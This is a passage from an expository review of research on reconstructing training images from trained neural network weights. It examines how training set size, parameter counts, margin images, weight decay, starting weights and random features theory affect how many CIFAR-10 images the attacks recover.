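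Neither idea explains the squared-error rows, where the number of reconstructed images falls steeply (from 33 to 20 to 4 at W = 100). The coefficients in the reconstruction equation may be part of the reason. With the logistic loss, the weights can depend mainly on a few images near the boundary, whereas with the squared error they can depend on most of the training set to a similar degree. A network whose weights depend on 500 images may hold too little information about any one of them for its reconstruction to pass the SSIM cut-off of 0.4, while a network whose weights depend mainly on a few dozen may still yield some reconstructions that pass. This is a guess that the counts can't confirm. Testing it would require checking whether the SSIM of the typical image falls gradually below the cut-off or most images are missing altogether.

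### Equal ratios, unequal results

Recent theoretical work, such as *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), still starts from the equation count. The grid can be used to test how well the ratio predicts the outcome.

A network with this layout has W(W + 3,074) parameters, so the ratio is approximately (W/n)(1 + W/3,073). For narrow networks this is close to W/n, which Buzaglo and colleagues use to describe the trend in their grid. Four of the training set sizes are also used as widths. When W = n, the ratio is 1.00 for 10 images, 1.02 for 50, 1.03 for 100 and 1.16 for 500.

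The share of training images reconstructed falls across these four networks, even though their width grows in proportion to the training set. The shares are 100, 44, 28 and 7.2 percent with the logistic loss, and 70, 50, 33 and 3.0 percent with the squared error. The task, the layout and the training procedure are the same throughout, so something else about larger training sets must make reconstruction harder.

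Extra parameters also stop helping well before the method recovers every image. At n = 50 with the logistic loss, widening the network from 50 to 1,000 neurons per layer raises the ratio from 1.02 to 26.5, but the number of good reconstructions only rises from 22 to 26. A shortage of equations can't explain why the other 24 images aren't recovered. They may be too far from the margin to have much influence on the weights.

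In the narrowest networks, however, the number of parameters does seem to limit how many images can be reconstructed. A network with W = 5 has only five blends of training images in its first layer, and five blends are generally enough to separate at most five images. The method recovers at most 4 images at W = 5 and 10 at W = 10, whichever loss is used. No network in the grid yields more images than it has neurons in its first layer. This limit isn't strict, since a recognisable picture doesn't require 3,072 exact values, but it fits the narrow networks well. Wide networks stay far below it, with at most 33 images at W = 100 and 54 at W = 1,000. Having too few parameters is therefore a plausible explanation for the failures at the top of the tables, but a poor one for those at the bottom.

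### A network trained on 5,000 images

Buzaglo and colleagues also tried one much larger training set, made up of 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, 50 from each of its 100 classes. The images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10. The network had two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. Some of the reconstructions were recognisable, though worse than those from smaller training sets, and only "a few dozens" had an SSIM above 0.4.

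This network has 30,720,000 weights and 10,000 constants in its first layer, 100,000,000 weights in its second, and 1,000,000 weights across its 100 output neurons. That makes 131,730,000 parameters for 15,365,000 unknowns, or about 8.6 parameters per unknown. The table compares this network with two from the logistic grid. Both the width and the training set are ten times larger in each row than in the row above.

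| Training images (n) | Width (W) | Parameters per unknown | Good reconstructions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100 | 2.07 | 23 | 46% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.65 | 49 | 9.8% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.57 | a few dozen | about 1% |

The ratio improves with each row, and the share falls to between a tenth and a fifth of its previous value. The number of good reconstructions stays in the tens.

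Part of the improvement in the ratio may help reconstruction less than it appears to, because three quarters of the largest network's parameters are in the second layer, which depends on the images only through the first layer's outputs. If only first-layer weights are counted, all three networks have exactly two for every pixel value in the training set. But even an unchanged ratio would not predict a fall from 46 percent to about 1 percent.

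### Possible causes

One possible cause is the search itself, which adjusts all the candidate images together, so the problem grows with the number of training images, n. With 2n candidates, a search has about 61,000 unknowns for 10 training images and about 3.1 million for 500. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop account of the same experiment, describes using slightly more candidates than training images for the largest network, which still means more than 15 million unknowns. Such a search is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

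The search also depends on the learning rate, the scale of the starting noise, a minimum for the coefficients, and the degree of smoothing. The method replaces the on-off step of ReLU neurons in the equations with a smooth curve, because the step gives the search no slope to follow. Buzaglo and colleagues typically drew 100 random combinations of these settings for each network, from ranges that span up to five powers of ten. If fewer combinations work when n is large, 100 draws will include fewer good ones. The paper lists the difficulty of finding good settings as a limitation of its method.

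The 5,000-image run somewhat supports this explanation. Most of its training images were on or close to the margin, so the theory allows for their recovery, and Buzaglo and colleagues took this as a sign that a better method might recover many more. The result also counts against the idea that the number of reconstructed images levels off because the number of margin images does, at least for a network with 100 classes. However, an image on the margin can have a very small coefficient and so contribute little to the weights.

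Another possibility is that networks with more training images are further from a stationary point when training stops. Haim and colleagues mention this and the complexity of the search as possible sources of the noise in their reconstructions. But when they stopped training a network after 10,000 passes, its loss was 0.0039, about a thousand times higher than after a million passes, and the reconstructions were of very similar quality. Convergence may therefore matter less than one might think. That comparison covered only one training set size (n = 500), though, and there are no measurements of how well the 5,000-image network satisfied its equations.

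A fairly simple check could separate these two explanations. Once the images are fixed, the reconstruction equation is linear in the coefficients. A researcher who has the training set could insert the true images, compute the best coefficients by least squares, and see how much error remains. If the true images satisfied the equation much better than the candidates did, the search would have failed. If the true images satisfied it poorly, the network would not have converged. If both sets satisfied it well, the equation would have several solutions. None of the three papers with size experiments reports this check.

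The largest run also differs from the grid in its number of classes and its optimiser. The number of classes probably doesn't explain the low share, because networks with more classes usually yield more images. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered 101 of 500 CIFAR-10 training images from a ten-class network and 40 of 500 from a two-class one.

The optimiser also differed. The networks in the grid used the whole training set for every weight update, while the 5,000-image network used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch. Haim and colleagues had already reconstructed images from a network trained on 500 images in batches of 50, so batches don't prevent reconstruction. But they gave no count for that network either, so batches could still reduce the number of reconstructed images. Neither the classes nor the optimiser can explain the fall within the grid,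 where both stay the same.

### Classifiers on top of image encoders

Someone with only 500 photographs is more likely to use transfer learning than to train a classifier from scratch. Transfer learning starts with a large network, the encoder, that someone else has already trained on a huge image collection. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the user trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. Oz and colleagues applied the reconstruction method to such classifiers, which they trained on photographs from the Food-101 collection to distinguish two groups of dishes (one included churros and Caesar salad, the other pizza and paella). With 100 training images, these classifiers were between 85 and more than 95 percent accurate on new photographs, depending on the encoder. The networks of Haim and colleagues never exceeded 79 percent on CIFAR-10.

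The attack first recovers embeddings from the small classifier, using the same equations as before with an embedding in place of each image. It then searches for an image that the encoder would turn into the recovered embedding. For one of the encoders, it uses an image generator to produce the image instead.

The encoders shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, and output an embedding of 768 numbers, so the first stage has 196 times fewer unknowns per image than it would with pixels. The default classifier has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 385,000 parameters. With 100 training images, that is 5.0 parameters per unknown, compared with 0.026 if the unknowns were pixels.

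This comparison holds the number of parameters fixed. A classifier with the same 500 neurons that took pixels as its input would need 500 weights for each of the 150,528 values, or about 75 million parameters, and its ratio would again be 5.0. For these two-layer classifiers, the ratio is roughly W/n whatever the length of the input. The embeddings reduce the absolute size of the problem, because the search has to find only 768 numbers per picture, a quarter as many as for a small CIFAR-10 image. The information needed to turn those numbers into a detailed photograph comes from the encoder's own training, so a sharp picture from the second stage doesn't mean that the small classifier stored 150,528 pixel values.

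Oz and colleagues varied the width of the classifier and trained it on up to 2,000 images. They counted an embedding as recovered if its cosine similarity with a candidate was above 0.75. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As in the pixel experiments, the method recovered more embeddings when the classifier had more parameters relative to the number of training images. They interpret this as support for the parameters-per-unknown ratio. But the number of training images is part of that ratio, so the trend would look the same if larger training sets made reconstruction harder for some other reason, as they do in the grid of Buzaglo and colleagues.

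These counts aren't comparable with the counts of images above an SSIM of 0.4. Oz and colleagues chose the 0.75 cut-off by computing both measures on reconstructions from a CIFAR-10 network, where the two agreed well from about that point upwards. The cut-off excluded some reconstructions with an SSIM above 0.4. That calibration used pixels, and the same angle between two embeddings may correspond to a different degree of visual likeness. Turning one embedding into a picture takes about half an hour on a graphics processor, so they did this only for the 40 or so best matches from a network. Some encoders were much harder to invert than others, so a recovered embedding doesn't always lead to a recognisable photograph.

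In the same paper, the number of embeddings recovered from one classifier trained on Food-101 embeddings began to rise after about 1,000 training steps and started to level off at about 2,000. The classifier's accuracy on new photographs kept improving until training ended at 10,000 steps. This suggests that, at least for a classifier this small, reconstruction doesn't depend on extremely long training.

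### Repeats, selection and larger training sets

A single reconstruction run on a network with W = 1,000 takes about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, so 100 runs take more than 33 hours. That may be why the grids have no repeats. Two comparisons with nearly the same reported setup suggest that repeats would vary a good deal. Both compare ten classes with two, using 500 CIFAR-10 images. In one, 101 images were recovered with ten classes and 40 with two, a factor of about 2.5. In the other, which Buzaglo and colleagues describe in their appendix, the factor is more than six. Differences in the starting weights might account for some of this discrepancy.

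The images in a training set of 500 might also be easier or harder to reconstruct than those in a set of 50. The totals don't show whether an image that the method recovers from the set of 50 is still recoverable after the owner adds 450 others. Researchers could test this by building each training set from the previous one and following the same images through all of them.

The experimenters used the training set to identify the successful reconstructions, and therefore the settings that worked, which may also distort the trend. Each run produces 2n candidates, so over 100 runs each training image is compared with 2,000 candidates at n = 10 and 100,000 at n = 500. A larger pool makes a chance resemblance more likely, which would inflate the counts for large training sets. The true decline could therefore be steeper than it appears in the tables. Comparing the same candidates with photographs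 from outside the training set would help estimate how many matches are due to chance.

The training sets are also very small. The largest in the grid has 1 percent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that their networks have only a few layers and lack the shortcut connections common in modern networks, and that the networks were trained for many passes without random changes to the images such as cropping or flipping. The grid can't be used to predict the share of training images that could be reconstructed from a standard network trained on all 50,000.

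More recent work of this kind has tended to develop new methods and theory on training sets of similar size. Habani and colleagues' comparison of optimisers used 100 and 500 images. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) studies kernel methods, which make predictions from an input's similarity to the training examples. Its comparison with earlier attacks on neural networks, including that of Haim and colleagues, uses 500 CIFAR-10 images and gives those attacks 1,000 candidates. The paper also includes an attack on networks with 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer, in which the attacker knows the weights from both before and after training.

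## Why networks trained on equally many images give up different numbers of them

Two networks with the same hidden layers and the same number of training images can yield very different numbers of reconstructions. The number of classes, the starting weights, and the penalty on large weights all affect the result. Some of these choices change how much information the weights hold about individual images, while others mainly change how well the reconstruction equation describes the weights.

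### Two classes and ten

Buzaglo and colleagues trained two networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images each, one with two classes of 250 images and the other with ten classes of 50. The two-class network yielded 40 good reconstructions and the ten-class network yielded 101. Both had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The ten-class network's extra output neurons add only about 9,000 weights to some four million, so the number of parameters per unknown is nearly the same.

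A ten-class network has ten outputs and picks the class with the highest one. The maximum-margin problem requires the output for the right class to exceed each of the other nine by at least 1. For 500 images, this makes 4,500 constraints, compared with 500 constraints for a two-class network. An image is on the margin if the output for its right class exceeds the next highest output by exactly 1.

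Buzaglo and colleagues at first gave every candidate image a separate coefficient for each rival class, and the attack failed. It worked once they kept a single coefficient per candidate, for the closest rival. They attribute this to having fewer unknowns. But with 1,000 candidates, the change removes only 8,000 coefficients from a search that still has more than three million pixel values, so it may have helped for some other reason. Because the change was to the search, not the training, a failed attack is weak evidence that a network's weights don't contain the images.

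One of the two networks may also have been trained further than the other. The paper gives a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01 for two-class networks and 0.5 for the ten-class one, with a million passes for both. Steps fifty times larger could have brought the ten-class network closer to a stationary point. The workshop account by Buzaglo and colleagues mentions only the rate of 0.5, so it is unclear whether the rates really differed.

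The more than sixfold difference in the paper's appendix comes from a series of networks with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 classes, again trained on 500 images each. If about 101 images were again reconstructed from the ten-class network, at most 16 were reconstructed from the two-class network, instead of 40. The paper doesn't explain this gap, and the only difference it reports is that the appendix includes the intermediate numbers of classes. The choice of classes may also have differed. The paper's usual two-class task groups all ten CIFAR-10 categories into animals and vehicles, but a series that goes on to three, four and five classes might start with two single categories, such as aeroplanes and cars.

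Buzaglo and colleagues also trained networks with 1, 5, 10 or 50 images in each class. For a given number of images per class, more classes led to more good reconstructions, even though the training set was larger. This is partly because a small training set limits the count, since a two-class network with one image per class can't yield more than two. The comparison at 50 images per class is more informative, because the training set grows from 100 images with two classes to 500 with ten. Judging by the appendix run, the number of reconstructions grew about sixfold, which would mean a slightly higher share of the training set. But a similar two-class network in their grid yielded 40 of its 100 training images, about twice the ten-class network's share of 101 out of 500.

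### How many images lie on the margin

Buzaglo and colleagues attribute these results to the number of margin images, since only those enter the reconstruction equation. More classes mean more boundaries, and each boundary depends on some margin images. Adding images to the same classes may add few margin images, because most of the new ones lie far from a boundary that the others already determine. As support, they note that the counts for 500 images in total were very similar to those for 50 images per class, so with two classes, 400 additional images made little difference.

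For linear classifiers, *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) studies when every training example lies on the margin. The test leaves out one example and finds the smallest weights that give each of the others an output of exactly +1 or −1, according to its class. If these weights give the left-out example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude above 1, that example is not needed to determine the classifier. All the examples lie on the margin only if this happens for none of them.

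Suppose that each of n examples consists of d independent Gaussian random numbers and that the labels are unrelated to them. If the weights are fitted to all but one example, the output for that example varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(n/d). The largest of n such outputs is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero, so it stays below 1 if d is greater than 2n log n. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that the change happens sharply at this point. For d = 3,072, the threshold is about 270 examples.

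However, few examples leave the margin just beyond the threshold. At n = 500, the standard deviation is about 0.4, and only around one example in a hundred would pass 1. With patternless data, the number of margin examples would therefore keep growing almost in proportion to n at the sizes in these experiments. That number can level off early only if the examples help predict one another's labels. Photographs of animals and vehicles do so to some extent, since the networks classify most new images correctly. Photographs also vary mainly along a few directions, which makes their effective dimension much lower than 3,072. The margin explanation is therefore plausible for photographs, but it depends on the data and does not apply to large training sets in general.

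The network trained on 5,000 images from 100 classes had most of its images on or near the margin, as the explanation predicts, but it yielded fewer good reconstructions than the ten-class network, which also had 50 images per class. A levelling-off in the number of margin images could explain why the number of good reconstructions stops rising in small two-class networks, but it can't explain why that number is low at 5,000 images.

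### Starting weights and longer training

Haim and colleagues got good reconstructions only when the first layer started with unusually small random weights. They drew these weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001, whereas standard schemes would use about 0.02. With standard starting weights and training sets of 10 and 50 images, the reconstructions were poorer, though some still clearly corresponded to training images.

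Nobody could have predicted this from the networks' performance. The two networks trained on 50 images both reached a training loss of 1.5 millionths. The one with small starting weights classified 72 percent of new images correctly, and the one with standard starting weights classified 74 percent correctly.

Haim and colleagues suspect that small starting weights speed up convergence to a stationary point. This makes sense because gradient descent only adds to the starting weights. Each first-layer neuron ends up with its random starting weights plus a blend of training images, while the reconstruction equation includes only the blend. In theory, the blend eventually becomes much larger than the starting weights, but this takes extremely long. The output of the three-layer network grows with the cube of the weights, so doubling q from 7 to 14 cuts the loss about a thousandfold but requires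 weights only 26 percent larger.

Large random starting weights therefore make the images harder to extract, but the trained weights may still contain as much information about them. An attacker who knew the starting weights could subtract them from the trained weights, and *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* bases its attack on this difference. However, the starting weights can affect which solution training reaches, so they may also change what information the trained weights contain about the images.

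The same arithmetic may explain why Haim and colleagues got such similar reconstructions after 10,000 passes and after a million. If only the scale of the weights changed, they grew by at most about 30 percent. Longer training mainly brings the weights closer to satisfying the equation, and most of the benefit seems to come early. Refael and colleagues argue that longer training protects the images, but their argument is also about reading the images from the weights, since it depends on how far away the false solutions can lie.

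Training images can be reconstructed from a network that doesn't fit every label. Haim and colleagues trained a network for 10,000 passes to tell odd from even handwritten digits. It still mislabelled some of its 500 training images, but the researchers reconstructed a large portion of the set.

Training in small batches probably makes little difference to how well the reconstruction method works. The method's equation refers only to the final weights, so it doesn't matter how training reached them, as long as it ended close enough to a stationary point. The network that Haim and colleagues trained in batches of 50 also reached the same loss as one that used all the images for every update. Without a count of good reconstructions, however, we don't know whether small batches change what the weights contain.

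### Weight decay

Weight decay removes the influence of the random starting weights much faster than longer training does. At every update, it shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty. Buzaglo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and, in some networks, a penalty of 0.001, so each update shrank the weights by one part in 100,000. Over a million updates, this shrinks what is left of the starting weights by a factor of about 22,000. With weight decay, they could reconstruct images from networks with standard starting weights.

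At some penalty strengths, two-class networks trained on 100 images yielded significantly more good reconstructions than a network with small starting weights and no penalty. The error on new images hardly changed, but more of the training images lay on the margin.

The second effect is on what the weights contain. Without a penalty, the outputs keep growing, and a few images come to dominate the weights. Weight decay stops this growth. If one image ends up at q = 2 and another at q = 4, their coefficients differ only by a factor of about 7, so images at somewhat different distances from the boundary can all leave a noticeable trace in the weights.

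Some of these networks also mislabelled training images, and training images could still be reconstructed from them. The maximum-margin theorem doesn't apply to these networks, but the weight-decay equation does. A mislabelled image has a negative q, so the equation gives it a larger coefficient than any correctly labelled image. Buzaglo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained with regression losses such as squared error, where the images with the highest loss were the easiest to reconstruct.

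### Convolutional networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, whereas the networks discussed so far connect every first-layer neuron to every pixel. Haim and colleagues tried and failed to reconstruct images from convolutional networks. Buzaglo and colleagues succeeded after adding weight decay. Their network, trained on 500 images, had 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels followed by a layer of 1,000 neurons. Filters this small can't contain a picture, so the later weights must hold most of the information. Because Buzaglo and colleagues changed the training, their success doesn't show whether the earlier networks lacked the information or held it in a form that didn't satisfy the equation.

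The size of the filters affected the number of reconstructions, but nobody has explained why. As the filters grew, the number fell, and at some intermediate sizes many networks yielded none. The number rose again as the filters approached 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the whole image.

The number of parameters doesn't explain this. If the filters move one pixel at a time and stay within the image, a network with 32 filters has about 28.8 million parameters with 3 by 3 filters, 9.3 million with 16 by 16 filters, and 131,000 with 32 by 32 filters. That is about 19, 6 and 0.09 parameters per unknown, so reconstruction improves again at the filter size that gives the fewest equations. A full-size filter is again a blend of whole training images, which may make the images easier to separate.

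Counts from convolutional and fully connected networks aren't strictly comparable because Buzaglo and colleagues average candidates differently for each. For fully connected networks, they average all candidates up to 10 percent further from the training image than the nearest one. For convolutional networks, they raise that limit to 50 percent.

### A better search on the same weights

Apart from the two versions of the ten-class attack, all the comparisons so far involve different trained networks, so the information in the weights may differ as well as how much of it the attack recovers. Shen and colleagues kept the weights the same and improved the search. When the search stalls, their method replaces a candidate image with two copies, each with half the original coefficient, and shifts them slightly in opposite directions. It chooses a direction in which moving the copies apart reduces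 the mismatch with the weights. If the original candidate lay between two training images, each copy can then move towards one of them.

They tested this on a network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using an attack that also relies on the starting weights. They picked 25 images that scored above a threshold with or without splitting, and 21 had a higher SSIM with it. Images with poor reconstructions changed little. The ordinary search had therefore missed some detail that the weights contain, but splitting mostly sharpened images that were already partly visible and revealed few new ones.

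With 500 training images and the method of Haim and colleagues, the reconstructions from the ordinary search improved at first and then got worse, even though the mismatch with the weights kept falling. An attacker who watched only the mismatch would have kept searching past the best result. Splitting made the reconstructions better again. Shen and colleagues didn't measure whether splitting helps more as the training set grows, which would show how much of the decline with n comes from the search.

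### One curve for each training recipe

A plot of reconstructions against n depends on the network's architecture, how it was trained and how it was attacked. The same architecture trained on 100 images can yield many good reconstructions with a suitable penalty, but few or none with standard starting weights and no penalty. The kind of image also matters. For random features models, *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction* proves that a narrower network is enough for reconstruction if the images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than each image has pixel values.

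Keeping the training recipe fixed can mean different things when the number of images changes. If the loss is a sum over the training images, going from 50 images to 500 makes it roughly ten times larger relative to an unchanged weight-decay penalty, while averaging the loss keeps the balance about the same. With batches of 50, one pass through the data takes 10 updates for 500 images and 100 for 5,000, so an experimenter has to choose whether to keep the number of passes or the number of updates equal.

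These choices could change the shape of the curve. Weight decay increases the number of reconstructions only at certain strengths, and the best strength may shift as n grows. A curve measured at a single strength could then fall partly because that strength is further from the best one. To check this, a researcher could try a range of strengths at every training set size and plot the highest count for each size. Buzaglo and colleagues varied weight decay for fully connected networks trained on 100 and on 500 images, but the smaller set had two classes and the larger one had ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of n.

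## A threshold in simple models: reconstruction when parameters exceed pixels times images

The random features model, a simpler kind of network, avoids many of these complications. Its trained weights start at zero, their final values have an exact formula, and every training image influences the result. Iurada and colleagues propose a law that an attacker can recover such a model's whole training set once the number of trained weights, p, is well above dn, the number of pixel values in the training set.

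### The random features model

The model has two layers. The first has p neurons, each with a fixed random weight for each of the d pixel values. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU. The p results are the features φ(x) of the image x. The second layer computes a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts only the p weights θ in that sum.

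So p excludes most of the model's weights. For CIFAR-10 images, a model with 3,072,000 trained weights also has 9.4 billion random ones. The attacker needs the random weights to compute features, but they contain no information about the training images.

Training minimises the squared error by gradient descent, starting from θ = 0. Every step adds some multiple of each training image's features to θ, so the trained weights are

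θ* = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ),

where the coefficients α₁, ..., αₙ depend on the labels and on how similar the images' features are. This has the same form as the equation behind the attack on small classifiers, because the gradient of the output with respect to θ is φ(x). But here it holds exactly, however long training lasts, and an image doesn't have to lie near a decision boundary to have a sizeable coefficient.

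The model can generally fit any n labels if p ≥ n, because each label gives one equation for the p weights. In reconstruction, the attacker knows the p weights and has to find the images and their coefficients. Iurada and colleagues rescale every image so that its squared values add up to d. This removes one unknown per image, and the coefficient adds one back, so there are dn unknowns. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, label fitting should become possible at p = 100 and reconstruction at p = 307,200.

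The scale dn had already appeared in research on robustness. A network needs p well above dn to fit its labels smoothly, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the output abruptly. Iurada and colleagues take this shared scale as a sign that robustness and reconstruction are connected. If so, a network large enough to be robust may also be large enough for its training images to be reconstructed.

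### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 is about n candidate images, rescaled in the same way as the training images. Suppose each training image's features equal some weighted sum of the candidates' features. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, every candidate is close to a training image, meaning that the distance between them becomes negligible compared with √d, the Euclidean norm of each image.

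The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The training images are independent draws from one distribution, and no single direction accounts for more than a bounded amount of the variation, however large d is.
- The neurons apply a smooth nonlinear function that meets a condition on its Hermite expansion, a series that separates the function's constant, linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. The constant and quadratic parts have to be zero and the linear part must not be. Among the parts of third order and above, at least one odd and one even part must be present.
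- The number of images n grows no faster than d, and p grows faster than dn(log d)².

For d = 3,072, (log d)² is about 64, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't give an exact number of weights for a real model. Photographs fit the first assumption poorly because they vary mainly along a few directions, and ReLU violates the second. The experiments, which mostly use ReLU, therefore test the law outside the conditions of the proof.

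The proof starts by comparing dimensions. When p is well above n, the features of the n training images are linearly independent and span an n-dimensional space. The span of the n candidates' features contains this space and has at most n dimensions, so the two spaces are the same. Each candidate's features are therefore a weighted sum of the training images' features, with some coefficients a₁, ..., aₙ.

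The next step rules out blends. If the neurons were linear, the average of two training images would have the average of their features, and a set of such averages could meet the condition of the theorem. So the proof uses only the nonlinear part of the features. In this part, the coefficient aᵢ is approximately the similarity between the candidate and training image i, and the squares of the coefficients must add up to about 1. The similarity depends on the third and higher powers of the cosine of the angle between the two images. A candidate that blends two perpendicular training images equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The cube of this is 0.35, and the squares of two such coefficients add up to only 0.25. The total can reach 1 only if the candidate points almost exactly along one training image or its negative. The condition on odd and even parts then excludes the negative.

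The attacker can try any candidate, so these approximations have to hold for all candidates at once. The errors are then about √(dn/p), up to logarithmic factors, so they are small only when p is much larger than dn.

Theorem 1 doesn't exclude duplicates, so several candidates could lie close to the same training image while other images have no candidate near them. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024), which states the same counting rule, describes how this can happen in a related attack. If the attacker requires only that the candidates leave the training loss at its minimum, one image that produces the right output can take the place of all the training images in a class.

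Under the same assumptions, Theorem 2 rules out duplicates when there are two training images. Suppose both candidates were close to x₁. With large coefficients of opposite sign, they could reproduce the features of x₁ and the way those features change when x₁ moves slightly. But neither contains much of the higher-order part of x₂'s features, so they couldn't reproduce x₂. With three images, the proof would have to treat three near-copies of one image separately from two near-copies plus a different image, and the number of cases grows rapidly with n. Iurada and colleagues suspect the result holds for any n but haven't proved it.

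### From the theorems to an attack

The theorems require the candidates' features to reproduce the features of every training image. An attacker can't check this because they have only θ*, a single weighted sum of those features.

The condition in the theorems amounts to knowing the n-dimensional space that the features span, which takes n(p − n) numbers to specify, far more than the p numbers in θ*. By the usual count, someone who knew the space would need only about d + n trained weights to determine the images. The theorems prove that p well above dn is enough for someone who knows more than the attacker does. They don't prove that reconstruction fails below dn, although Iurada and colleagues cautiously suspect it does, because p weights may have too few bits to specify all the images.

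Their attack searches for n candidates whose features can reproduce θ*. It minimises the squared length of the part of θ* outside the span of the candidates' features. The search starts from random noise and stops when this remainder is below one ten-millionth of the squared length of θ*. There is no proof that the remainder is zero only for the training images, or that gradient descent can reach zero.

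### Experiments with 100 photographs

Iurada and colleagues trained random features models of many sizes on 50 frog images and 50 truck images from CIFAR-10. To measure the reconstruction error, they paired each training image with a different candidate reconstruction so that the average distance was as small as possible, then divided that distance by √d. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and images at right angles to the originals would score 1.41. Each candidate can be paired with only one training image, so duplicates raise the error.

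The training loss fell to zero at about p = 100, as expected, but the reconstruction error dropped only when p was on the order of dn = 307,200. At p = 10dn = 3,072,000, all 100 reconstructed images looked almost the same as the originals. The results barely differed across four random seeds.

The models with between 100 and 307,200 weights are the most informative about what limits reconstruction. For these models, the search also reduced the remainder to practically zero, but the candidates it found weren't the training images. Iurada and colleagues measured how much of the true images' features lay outside the span of the candidates' features. That amount stayed large until p passed roughly dn, then fell sharply along with the reconstruction error.

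So below the threshold, the search had found false solutions to the equation, and a better search wouldn't have helped. The weights contain little other information about the images. The attack doesn't use the constraint that each training image's output must equal its label, but this would add only one condition per image, against 3,072 unknowns. To identify the true images, the attacker would need outside knowledge, such as what photographs look like.

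Iurada and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings:

- They recovered 20 larger photographs from Tiny-ImageNet (d = 12,288), again at p = 10dn, which is about 2.5 million weights.
- With random points on a sphere in place of photographs, the error approached zero once p exceeded dn for each of four combinations of d (30 or 100) and n (20 or 100).
- The logistic loss gave the usual threshold on 100 random points with d = 100.
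- A penalty on large weights hardly moved the threshold, even when it was very strong. With the penalty fixed, its effect becomes negligible as p grows.
- Deleting some of the trained weights after training raised the number of weights that the attack needed.

The attacker doesn't need to know n in advance. With 50 training images and p = 10dn, a search with too few candidates gave pictures that mixed several training images. A search with 60 candidates recovered all 50 images, plus ten duplicates. An attacker could therefore increase the number of candidates until the first duplicate appears.

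### Photographic negatives

With another random seed, some of the 100 CIFAR-10 images were reconstructed as negatives, with light and dark reversed, even though p was 10dn and the search had converged. ReLU turns an input z into z/2 + |z|/2, and the second term is the same for an image and its negative. Only the linear term distinguishes them, and it does so unreliably because blends of images can reproduce linear terms.

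When Iurada and colleagues replaced ReLU with the sum of ReLU and tanh, an S-shaped function, the same seed produced no negatives. This is consistent with the condition on odd and even parts, although the new function still breaks other parts of the assumption. The ambiguity matters little for privacy because anyone can recognise a negative and invert it. The error measure uses whichever sign gives the better match.

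### Networks that train every layer

Iurada and colleagues also attacked networks with all layers trained. They computed features with the trained earlier layers and replaced θ* with the change in the last layer's weights during training, so the attacker needs to know that layer's starting weights.

For two-layer networks trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, the reconstruction error began to fall when the last layer alone had more than dn = 30,720 weights. Networks with shortcut connections (ResNets) trained on ten images of frogs and trucks behaved similarly, as did vision transformers trained on five images. With 100 images and 4dn weights in the last layer, the reconstructions from a two-layer network were visually indistinguishable from the originals.

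The threshold counts only last-layer weights, and these networks have many more weights in total. The two-layer network has ten output neurons, so a last layer with 30,720 weights means 3,072 hidden neurons and about 9.5 million weights in the whole network. For 100 images at 4dn, the total is about 379 million. By contrast, Buzaglo and colleagues recovered all ten training images, by their lenient SSIM cut-off, from a network with 30,840 weights in total. They trained their network differently, but their attack used every layer. The threshold therefore applies to an attack that takes its equations only from the last layer. The other layers may hold enough information to recover the images even when the last layer is well below the threshold.

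### The threshold for a fixed architecture

For a fixed p, the threshold p = dn is reached at n = p/d images. A random features model for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072,000 trained weights has its threshold at 1,000 images, and the clean recovery at p = 10dn corresponds to 100 images. The same model could fit the labels of up to about 3 million images, but above 1,000 images its weights would no longer determine the images.

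This reading is an inference, because the experiments mostly kept the training set fixed and varied p. The tests with random points come closest to a direct check. For d = 100, the threshold is 2,000 weights with 20 points and 10,000 weights with 100 points. A model with 6,000 weights would have three times the threshold for 20 points but only 60% of the threshold for 100, so adding 80 points should make the full set unrecoverable.

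Taken literally, the law predicts that all n training images are recovered as long as n is below roughly p/d. It doesn't predict how many can be recovered beyond that, because it is about recovering the whole set, and a few good reconstructions among many bad ones can give the same average error as uniformly poor ones. Iurada and colleagues suggest that unusual images might still be recoverable when p is below the threshold. Shen and colleagues similarly conjecture that an attacker can approximate some images even when there are too few equations to determine all of them.

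### A guarantee for the attack itself

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, by Tansley, Makhlouf, Massart and Cartis, closes part of the gap between the theorems and the attack. It assumes that the attacker has found candidates and coefficients that reproduce θ* exactly. If the random features model is wide enough, then with high probability every training image has a candidate within a distance Δ, which can be any value up to the smallest distance between two training images. If Δ is half that smallest distance, no candidate can match two images, so the result excludes duplicates for any n.

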